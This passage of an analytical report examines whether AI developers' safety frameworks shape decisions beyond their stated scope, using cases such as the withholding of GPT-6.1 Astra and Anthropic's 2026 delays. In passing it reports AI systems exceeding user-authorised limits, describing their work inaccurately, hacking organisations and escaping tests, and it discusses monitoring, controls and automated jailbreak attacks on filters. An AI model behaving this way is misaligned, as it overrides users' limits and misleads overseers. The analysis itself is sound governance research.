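Anthropic cited the threshold in its explanation, and it probably would not have written this kind of report at this point without the threshold. That is good evidence of influence, but the evidence that the influence went beyond the policy is much weaker. The policy already covered sabotage and automated research. Anthropic also had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, which it admitted had become difficult. A strict reader could conclude that the policy came close to requiring the report.

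A less flattering explanation is that writing the report let Anthropic provide one of the things the threshold called for without declaring that the model had crossed it. This would fit the incentive GovAI described, but nothing Anthropic wrote about the report shows that it acted on that incentive.

The influence may have come partly from a policy that was not yet in force. Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, required the company to publish Risk Reports regularly. Employees who were already preparing that version may have treated the Opus 4.6 report as an early example of what it would require.

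### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what the user had authorised, or for how it described its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

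Jain described a trade-off in training such models. A model that gives up at obstacles is of little use, but one that keeps going may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, but it did not respect its limits reliably enough.

None of the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model exceeding its authority, but the framework could still have indirectly required OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. A month earlier, OpenAI had been unable to rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar hacking skills, OpenAI would have needed adequate safeguards before releasing it, and safeguards might well be inadequate if a model with those skills ignores its instructions.

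OpenAI most likely applied an internal release standard for the model's behaviour, separate from its published thresholds for dangerous ability. Jain told the press that the company has an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for new models, but did not mention the framework or its cybersecurity category in the remarks that CBS News quoted. KTVU also reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns.

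This standard may have grown out of the framework. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules at the time and may have been applying a requirement it had not yet published. The same people may also have judged the model under both sets of rules. Without internal records, this remains a guess.

The decision may also have had nothing to do with a framework. Customers have reason to avoid a product that goes beyond its instructions and describes its work poorly, so ordinary quality control could have led to the same decision. OpenAI was also under scrutiny. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and late in the week before the announcement it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites. President Trump was due to meet executives from OpenAI and its rivals the next day. A wish for publicity is a less convincing explanation, since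 the Wall Street Journal reported the decision first.

GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a clear example of a company withholding a model for a reason its framework does not list. However, there is no direct evidence that the framework influenced the decision, so the case is a poor example of spillover.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that AI developers should slow down enough to work safely. He proposed new laws and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

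Press reports mixed up several separate decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attached the six weeks to a model's public release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, attached them to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* did the same and treated the release pause as a separate matter. This matches Amodei's own words. Anthropic had made four changes:

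- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- It delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.
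- It began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

Amodei said that Anthropic's pretraining delay was not a response to any particular incident. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models. It is unclear whether those standards came from the framework.

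Whether Anthropic's policy required the pause in general releases depends on which misuse the classifiers were meant to catch. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must maintain filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. If the company feared that new models would get around those filters, the policy may have required at least part of the pause. Johnson's report linked the delay to hacking, for which the policy has no threshold. Amodei did not specify the kind of misuse in the passage Johnson quoted.

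Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet at the standard "that we believe more capable models require." This follows the framework's basic logic that more capable models need stronger safeguards. If Anthropic applied that logic to hacking, the pause extended the framework by analogy. But people who have never read a safety framework also expect stronger precautions for more dangerous tools, so the wording is weak evidence that the framework influenced the pause.

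The policy requires less of Anthropic when it deploys a model internally. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it does not have to stop employees from using the model in the meantime. The internal delay therefore seems to have gone further than the policy required. Since Anthropic was strengthening its monitoring and controls, it was probably addressing risks that the policy already covers.

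The delay to pretraining is harder to judge because Anthropic stated on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which can trigger two duties to delay that depend on its competitors. Probably neither duty applied. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have had clear evidence of a lasting lead. It could also hardly have had strong evidence that every competitor was well protected, after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their tests.

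The order of events also suggests that Anthropic was not simply following the rule. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the filing that US companies publish before selling shares to the public. Two weeks later, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, though it may have expected to reach that conclusion and planned the delay accordingly.

The delay fits better with a less formal part of the policy, its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic does not promise to follow these unilaterally, but describes them as the "north star" for planning its own protections. For automated research, the recommendations include security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, close monitoring of AI systems inside the company, and strong evidence that developers have not trained dangerous goals into their models.

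Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026 closely follows these recommendations. Mathur reports that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own. It moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. Some of them were senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

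This suggests that the framework can guide decisions through non-binding recommendations. The policy covers both the theft of model weights and the automation of research, so this still isn't spillover. Anthropic seems to have gone further than it had to on risks it had already promised to manage. In version 3.4, it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases where its stated duties do not apply.

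Anthropic had plenty of other reasons to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, several of whom had broken with the company. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. The company had also disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Amodei denied that an incident prompted the pretraining delay, but the events of that summer may still have made everyone more cautious.

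The stock market listing raises the question of whether the pause was publicity. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. Tech Trenches points out that the announcement may not explain the rise, because a major index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The company's latest products were therefore already on sale when it announced the pause.

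The October filing makes publicity a weaker explanation for the pretraining delay itself. Anthropic disclosed the delay among the risks to investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Publicity may better explain why Amodei gave the delay so much prominence in his essay a month later. The filing mentioned only protecting the weights from theft, while the essay also gave alignment as a reason.

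Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training really begins. This is a fair reason not to rely on the dates, though the objection may be too strong now that outside evaluators, including METR, have what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to the company's models. That access may not cover training schedules.

### How the cases compare

The table lists a verdict for each decision that a company appears to have made itself. "Within scope" means the framework covers the subject, even if it did not require the decision.

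| Case | Did the text require it? | Did the company cite the framework or use its process? | Would the decision probably have differed without it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Yes | Probably, at least in the safeguards that were ready | Compliance |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No, on Anthropic's finding; a strict reader could disagree | Yes, it cited the threshold | Probably | Strong influence, within scope |
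| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | It ran the policy's evaluations but denied that the policy required the decision | Perhaps in the form of access; probably not in the decision to withhold | Outside the thresholds; spillover plausible but unproven |
| Safeguards for Astra's possible Critical cyber ability, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, it applied the framework's Critical level | Unclear | Compliance |
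| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably not, unless its hacking ability brought it under the safeguard rules | OpenAI cited a general bar for safety and alignment | Unclear | Probably another internal standard; no direct evidence of spillover |
| Pause in Anthropic's general releases, announced November 2026 | Perhaps in part, depending on the kind of misuse | Amodei used similar reasoning | Unclear | Spillover possible if the concern was hacking |
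| Delay to full internal deployment at Anthropic, announced November 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown | Unclear | Extra caution, probably within scope |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, disclosed October 2026 | Probably not | The work matches the policy's recommendations | Perhaps in the choice of protections | Influence plausible, within scope |

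## Why would an organisation apply a policy outside its own terms?

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview resembled the plan in its old watch list, which had already lapsed. If the list still shaped the decision, employees were following a document that no longer applied. Researchers who study armies and bureaucracies have several explanations for why people do this. Others argue that a written policy often has little effect on an organisation's work even when it applies.

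### What doctrine is

Doctrine is an organisation's authoritative, shared account of how it should act, and it guides judgement where no specific rule applies. Most of the literature on it concerns armies. Harald Høiback, a Norwegian lieutenant colonel, considers the word still ambiguous after more than a century of military use. He defines it as "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war and military operations," as quoted in *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023).

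In his book on doctrine, Høiback concludes that it can be a tool of command, change or education. A safety framework can be all three. Executives can use it to tell staff which tests to run, or to push the company into building protections it lacks. Employees can learn from it how to think about a dangerous model. This educational use is the most likely to carry over to risks the framework leaves out, because someone who has learned to ask what a model could help an attacker do can ask that about any model.

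*Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay, 2016) summarises political scientist Barry Posen's argument that armies adopt doctrine to manage uncertainty. An army spends most of its existence at peace, with few chances to practise realistically, and then has to fight another organisation trying to destroy it. Doctrine gives commanders a common way of thinking and helps hold their units together. It also shows civilians what resources the army needs, signals to allies and enemies that it is ready, and motivates its members.

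AI companies similarly write frameworks for disasters that have not happened and that they cannot fully rehearse. They have less evidence to work from than armies, which can study past wars.

Doctrine leaves more to judgement than a rule or procedure does. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes procedures as detailed steps that soldiers carry out the same way in all circumstances. NATO calls its doctrine authoritative but adds that it "requires judgement in application." A plan is narrower than doctrine because it assigns tasks for a particular operation. A strategy sets the goals and how to use the available means to reach them.

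Doctrine and strategy can conflict. In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, the doctrine of the time suggested attacking strategic targets in Serbia itself. Political leaders intervened in the choice of targets, and aircraft attacked Serbian forces in Kosovo instead, which frustrated the general in charge of the air forces.

Anthropic's policy mixes rules, plans and doctrine. Its 2025 requirement to add ASL-3 safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had reached the weapons threshold was a rule. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a plan. The idea that more capable models need stronger safeguards works as doctrine, because an employee can apply it to a model nobody had in mind when the policy was written. For example, an employee could at least start from that idea when considering a voice-cloning model, which the weapons rule doesn't cover.

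*What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* shows that this depends little on people reading the text. The researcher, a serving officer, followed a multinational NATO division through a year of training and interviewed 33 commanders, staff officers and doctrine writers elsewhere. At the division's headquarters, the researcher never saw a staff officer consult written doctrine, and staff followed standard procedures in their daily work. Yet officers readily referred to doctrinal principles when they discussed the exercises, and officers who shared the same manuals understood them differently.

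A framework could have the same unseen influence at an AI company, but this is easy to claim about any cautious decision and hard to disprove. Jackson, another scholar of doctrine the study discusses, sees doctrine as an expression of beliefs an army already holds. Applied to AI companies, his view supports the rival explanation that cautious decisions come from a shared safety culture, which the framework merely records.

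### Four ways a policy can spread

The simplest explanation is that using an existing procedure takes less effort than devising a new one. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers look for solutions close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and stop when they find one that is good enough.

Graham Allison used this idea in *Essence of Decision* (1971) to explain puzzles in the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba in the pattern they used at home and left them uncamouflaged, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. Allison argued that the crews followed their usual procedure in a place where it no longer made sense.

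Suppose an AI company discovers two weeks before a launch that its model is unexpectedly good at impersonating people. It already has testers, a review committee and a filter for weapons questions. Designing a separate process for impersonation could take months, so staff adapt what they have.

Another reason, which Philip Selznick gave in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), is that people come to value an organisation and its methods beyond what the task requires. Cavalry officers, for example, stayed loyal to the horse long after machine guns had made charges suicidal. Employees who have spent years on a safety framework may likewise see it as part of what makes their company worth working for. They would then want to hold a persuasive chatbot to the framework's standards even if a simpler method would do.

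A policy can also spread because people change a routine as they carry it out. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland (2003) distinguished people's general idea of a routine from what particular people do on particular occasions, and both from the written procedure. Each performance can change the general idea. For example, a tester in a weapons review might notice a fraud problem and add a note about it. If the next reviewer copies the format, everyone might assume a year later that the review includes checking for fraud, although nobody has edited the framework.

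Function creep is a similar process in technology. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) describes it as the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes, and lists policy spillovers among related ideas. Koops defines it as a change that imperceptibly transforms what the system properly does, and that people can therefore contest. An article from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues against treating such growth as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems.

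Koops's definition concerns systems that process data, so it applies directly to a framework's filters but only by analogy to a written policy. If a classifier screens for questions about pathogens, engineers can add another topic to it in an afternoon, and after enough additions the company has a general content filter that nobody decided to build. A framework's tools may therefore be extended to new uses faster than its principles are.

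### Why there might be little spillover

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a reason to expect organisations to do less than their policies require. They argued that many organisations adopt formal policies and departments because society regards these as the mark of a proper organisation, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the policies work. Following the policies closely often conflicts with efficiency, so organisations leave gaps between their formal structure and their daily work. Managers avoid inspecting that work closely and trust that everyone is doing their job.

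After sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, a developer without one looked irresponsible. It could publish a framework and hire a small team to maintain it, while engineers and sales staff went on setting the launch dates. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card looks more like this than like doctrine. A framework that does not control the weapons decisions it covers is unlikely to control decisions outside its scope, such as those about voice cloning.

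Frameworks are especially open to this problem because the disasters they address are rare. A factory with a useless quality policy gets complaints about its products, but a company with useless bioweapons safeguards may not find out for years.

Even so, the theory is consistent with some kinds of spillover. Customers and lawmakers may rely on a framework that has no effect inside the company. A product manager may also skip a review, trusting that the safety team has checked everything. Meyer and Rowan's argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that organisations extend a framework by analogy or carefully reuse its tests.

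The explanations predict different things about what staff would do with a risk that their framework does not list.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made procedures are cheap | Staff borrow the framework's tests mostly when time is short | They keep using them when a better test is just as quick |
| Staff value the framework for itself | They insist on its standards even when a simpler method would do | They drop its standards as soon as nobody requires them |
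| Practice drifts from the text | Reviews take in new topics, and teams differ, while the text stays the same | Every team's reviews match the text closely |
| Tools gain new purposes | Engineers add topics to a filter one at a time, with no decision to widen its role | Leaders openly decide on the wider role in advance |
| Formal policy stays apart from real work | Framework language appears in public documents but not in internal debates, and launches go ahead when tests run late | Teams accept real costs to meet its standards when no outsider is watching |

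Public announcements are poor evidence for distinguishing doctrine from ceremony, because both would produce them. A company privately delaying a deployment over a risk outside its framework would be much more informative.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy affects its real work, at least within the policy's scope. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky credits something very like the policy with getting the company to make its defences against jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses as strong as they are. If he is right, Meyer and Rowan's theory does not describe that part of Anthropic. But he also warns that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may meet its letter rather than its spirit. The same company could therefore take one part of its framework seriously and treat another as a formality.

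### Do staff treat a framework as doctrine?

The most direct evidence comes from a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company recorded and published in late 2024. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of annotated excerpts, identifies most of the speakers. Tom Brown compared the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to the US Constitution, which he thinks keeps the country on course partly because Americans get angry at anyone who treads on it. He said the RSP is "like the holy document for Anthropic" and concluded that it was worth going through many drafts to get it right.

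Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the policy "forces unity". If a team is out of line with the company's safety values, the policy blocks what it wants to do. He also wanted the policy to constantly remind people to make safety part of product planning.

Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, came closer to describing doctrine. She wanted everyone at the company to know the policy's main goals, and gave the example of a factory worker who notices that a seatbelt doesn't connect properly. The worker can spot the fault even if no checklist mentions it, because she understands what a seatbelt is for. An employee who understood the policy in the same way might also spot a danger that it doesn't list.

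Other remarks suggest that the policy's testing practices had already spread through the company. One co-founder said that every team basically produces evals, or tests of what a model can do. Another thought the specifics might change a lot, but that "building the muscle of just doing it" was the really valuable part. If employees share that view, the habit of testing could outlast any particular threshold, as Anthropic's cyber tests outlasted its watch list.

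Yet the founders also praised the policy for limiting what people worry about. Daniela Amodei said that writing down the company's concerns stops anyone from using the word "safety" to derail a project or force one through. Dario Amodei added that the policy keeps staff from worrying about every small thing. He compared constant false alarms to a building whose fire alarm goes off every week, so people ignore it when there is a real fire.

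An employee who accepted that lesson might not address fraud or manipulation because the policy does not mention them. The co-founder in charge of computing power described using the policy to reassure outside partners who expect slow progress, since it calls for extreme measures only once models become much more capable. This if-then structure can also reassure employees that nothing needs to be done yet. The conversation is therefore evidence of a shared way of thinking about safety, but only weak evidence that employees apply it beyond the risks listed in the policy.

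The founders' statements are limited evidence because they were speaking for publication, and leaders whose policy was mostly for show would praise it too. None of them gave an example of the policy settling a question outside its scope. The annotator of the excerpts was unconvinced even about its effect within that scope, responding "I would agree if the RSP was stronger" to claims that it unites the company and gives every team a reason to make progress on safety.

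About fourteen months later, Karnofsky complained that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". He had thought of the original as a first version that Anthropic would keep improving, and was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design.

Brown's phrase "holy document" and Karnofsky's "sacred cow" make their disagreement look larger than it was, since both wanted Anthropic to keep revising the policy. Brown thought reverence for the policy would make people take it seriously, while Karnofsky thought it made mistakes harder to correct.

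Karnofsky's complaint seems to support Selznick, because people were defending the policy's commitments regardless of whether each one reduced risk. But they may have had a practical reason. Someone who expects AI companies to behave badly under pressure will want their promises to be hard to change, and Karnofsky accepts that this worry is fair up to a point. He was also leading the rewrite, so he had an interest in presenting resistance to it as excessive reverence. The reverence also had limits, since Anthropic still dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally.

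Neither phrase establishes how ordinary employees behave. Karnofsky reports colleagues hesitating to change a safeguard because they would have to explain the change publicly, but that shows concern about accountability more than belief in a doctrine. In a study like the one at the NATO division, a researcher could ask employees at several companies how they would handle a voice-cloning model and see whether they used the framework's ideas without prompting.

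### When doctrine helps and when it misleads

Doctrine is most useful when a risk is new and there is little time. Suppose that two days before a launch, testers find that a model can talk lonely users into sending money to strangers. If the company has only a list of banned weapons topics, its staff must first argue about whether this is a safety problem, who should decide, and how much proof they need. Staff who share a doctrine can skip much of that argument because they already know whom to call and are used to adding protections when they cannot rule out serious harm. The Modern War Institute similarly argues that soldiers under fire need a common language because they must pass on information quickly and accurately.

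The same shared habits can mislead people when the danger changes. According to Fay, the military historian Antulio Echevarria found that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the US armed forces kept their Cold War doctrine and added new information technology to it, without developing ideas suited to other kinds of conflict. Fay thinks budgets were part of the reason. Military leaders accepted a plan to shrink the forces by a quarter partly because it spared them more fundamental changes. So an organisation may keep an outdated doctrine to protect its position, whether or not its members still believe in the doctrine.

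*What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* recounts a study by Eden that shows how a standard can hide a danger. After the Second World War, American planners tried to work out how much damage nuclear weapons would do by fire as well as by blast. The work on fire gradually ended, and the handbooks and routines that planners relied on covered only blast. Because no event tested their predictions, the omission went uncorrected even as the United States built enough weapons to set the whole world on fire.

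AI companies could make the same mistake by applying a standard for one risk to another. Anthropic's weapons safeguards rely heavily on filters. With hacking, a filter strict enough to stop someone from exploiting a security flaw could also stop someone from repairing it. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by giving defenders access first.

The weapons standard fits emotional manipulation even less well. A chatbot might harm a teenager over hundreds of messages that each look innocent, and a filter that judges messages one at a time could miss all of them. The harm would also fall far below a threshold meant for mass deaths, so the model would pass if the company relied on that standard.

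Good doctrine is supposed to prevent this by leaving room for judgement, but people can praise judgement without ever using it. A general told the NATO researcher that a commander must be ready to send tanks through a forest in single file, 20 metres apart, if the situation requires it. When the researcher asked whether he had ever seen anyone give such an order, the general had not, because the exercises followed a script that did not allow it.

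## How does a framework change decisions inside a company?

A safety framework affects daily work only when people turn its text into tasks, deadlines and approvals. Anthropic appears to have described this process in more detail than its rivals, so most of the evidence comes from one company.

### From a public goal to finished work

Hundreds of people take part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards anyone who finds a worrying jailbreak. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing an internal method that could attack its weapons filters as effectively as all of them combined. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027, but had only "moderate confidence" that it would. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties it ran on its biological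 weapons filters between April and September.

The goal came from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of public targets that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version. It must report whether it met each goal, and it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. The company intends the Roadmap as a forcing function, because meeting the goals requires several teams to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

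By April 2026, Anthropic had reported completing two more goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards. The report is the kind of dull task that a busy company puts off, so publishing the goal may have helped. But Anthropic assesses its own progress and deliberately picks goals it thinks it can reach, so a completed goal does not prove that publishing it caused the work to be done. An automated attacker, for example, is useful enough that the company might have built one anyway.

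The policy also affects employees' work when the company prepares to launch a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do. If the model needed stricter protections, they also wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that those protections were good enough. Both reports made recommendations about deployment and went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An engineer working on a filter therefore knew that both of them would have to approve a report on how well it worked.

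### Who can stop a model

The table lists the main powers under OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

| Person or body | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models; interprets the policy; oversees resources for carrying it out; handles reports of possible breaches | Makes the final decision on a Risk Report jointly with the chief executive |
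| Chief executive, Anthropic | Decides with the officer whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models | Needs approval from the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Board, Anthropic | Approves changes to the policy; receives quarterly updates on reported breaches | Usually learns of a decision on a Risk Report after the executives have made it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Advises the board on policy changes; since late April 2026, can also request outside review of Risk Reports | Has no routine say over individual launches under the policy |
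| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards | Company leaders can reject its advice |
| Board and its safety committee, OpenAI | Oversee leaders' decisions; the board can reverse them | Depend largely on what executives tell them |

Anthropic's officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer approves decisions as well as giving advice. But the officer is an employee, and version 3.1 does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

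Anthropic's board and Trust also have slightly less opportunity to object to a deployment while they can still affect the outcome. Under version 2.2, executives who decided to deploy a model had to share the decision with both bodies before moving forward. Version 3.1 asks them to share it promptly after they approve a Risk Report.

The officer's discretion is one way the policy can influence decisions that its rules do not settle. Version 2.2 let the officer order a full assessment of a model that the quick screening would have exempted. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training until the stronger safeguards were in place. The rules required neither step, so the same policy could have been run quite differently depending on how cautious the officer was.

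Other employees have some ways to check their leaders. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff with regular clearance, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. At least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer must receive these breach reports. For its report on the alignment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). These arrangements make it harder for executives to publish a claim that their technical staff know to be false, but they do not let those staff block a launch.

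### Karnofsky's account of the filters

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the fullest account of how the policy works in practice. He began advising Anthropic on it about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a personal view on the day the new version took effect.

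His main example of success is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy put pressure on the company to defend against jailbreaks. Besides building the filters, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Anthropic also had to get the companies that offer its models on their own platforms to run the same filters.

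The people doing this work had different managers and priorities, and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky credits the policy with giving them a goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. The Responsible Scaling Officer was involved in many decisions that could affect the goal and met regularly with people from different departments. Karnofsky advised teams on what they needed to do. He thinks that without this coordination, only some people would have prioritised the filters, and a single weak point would have left the models vulnerable.

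This is direct testimony that a framework changed what a company did, and it is plausible. Filters that stop amateurs from making weapons bring in little money and annoy paying customers, so an ordinary product team would be tempted to weaken them. Karnofsky similarly describes the goal as an odd one for a business to prioritise.

He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Anthropic became very good at resisting jailbreaks on a few topics, and he asks whether it would have been better to be fairly good on many. His question suggests that a framework can affect risks outside its scope even when nobody applies it to them. If a company moves its best filter engineers to biology because the policy requires it, its defences against fraud may suffer from the loss of people and attention. None of the five forms of spillover describes this well, since nobody has extended the framework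 or treated a pass as clearance.

### What happened to security

Karnofsky describes a similar drawback in security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits slow a theft and give the company more time to notice it.

He thinks the policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity, which he considers good, and to focus more on protecting model weights, which he considers mixed. He worries that the company underinvested in "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. Anthropic reportedly fixed thousands of security issues in the autumn of 2026. That is consistent with a backlog of ordinary repairs, but the company could also have become much better at finding faults.

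Employees disagreed about what the standard required, and could in good faith have set out to build different defences. Some believed that Anthropic was trying to stop skilled technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic settled the wording in version 2.2 of the policy by excluding sophisticated insiders.

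The policy was less effective at driving preparation for the next level of safeguards. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without slowing development drastically. The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. The options seemed to be long shots that would probably waste resources, or gradual improvements in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time over five kilometres by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for a world record.

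### How far to trust the testimony

Karnofsky saw the work from inside Anthropic and admits failures that the company had no need to publicise, which makes his account more credible. But the admissions also help him defend a rewrite that kept public goals, which he says worked, and dropped rigid safeguard levels, which he says caused trouble.

In its announcement that day, Anthropic also credited the policy with giving it a reason to develop the filters. This is hardly independent confirmation, since Karnofsky had led the work it announced. Planning documents from the filter team, or interviews with engineers who had wanted to work on something else, would be better evidence of what the policy changed.

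Anthropic's reports on its own compliance have a similar weakness, because the company chooses which lapses to report and decides how serious they are. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses and two others posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the three-day delay without the disclosure. Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

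Nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable account of how a framework changed the company's work. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a high bar for releases but did not explain how staff had applied it.

The best-known criticism from a former OpenAI employee is broader. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI had published the first version of its framework five months earlier. His complaint fits Meyer and Rowan's picture of a formal policy that has little effect on daily work. But Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. His statement also did not trace the framework's effect on any particular launch, so it is better evidence about the company's culture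 than about its framework.

### Having to explain a change

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wanted a document explaining to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on this safeguards report, found writing it useful. The team had to gather information from many parts of the company, which showed them where the defences were weakest and which parts of their argument mattered most.

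The report continued to affect decisions after it was finished. Karnofsky has seen many discussions about exempting customers from the filters or changing how the filters work. In them, people often point out that if they make a change, "we'll have to explain why" in the next update to the report. He thinks this discourages changes that would increase risk but still lets the company make them when it has a good reason.

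Suppose a vaccine company asks Anthropic to turn off the biology filter for its researchers. The capability threshold establishes that the model needs a filter, but does not determine who should be exempt. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic had to set criteria for such users and show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent protection. A manager still has plenty of room to be generous, but one who expects to defend the decision in public may exempt one laboratory instead of the whole company, or ask for closer monitoring first.

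Anthropic turned this informal pressure into a rule in version 3 of its policy. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations." It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. In Risk Reports, Anthropic must also explain how it made past decisions about some internal deployments and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. The policy does not forbid those deployments, but the people who approve them know that a later report will discuss their choice.

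A reporting duty can therefore affect decisions that no threshold governs, but not all of these effects are spillover. An exemption from the biology filter is within the policy's scope, so the duty is meant to affect it. Engineers who want to simplify a system that monitors for both weapons research and hacking might keep the stronger version for hacking too, because they would have to explain any change in the next Risk Report. That would be spillover, but Karnofsky gives no example of it.

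He also reports that people often raise the point, but not how often it changes the outcome. Anthropic can limit the duty, since it decides which changes are noteworthy and could describe its safeguards more vaguely so that fewer changes need explaining. The duty might also lead staff to keep a filter that blocks too many harmless biology questions, because loosening it would require a public explanation.

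### From weapons filters to hacking

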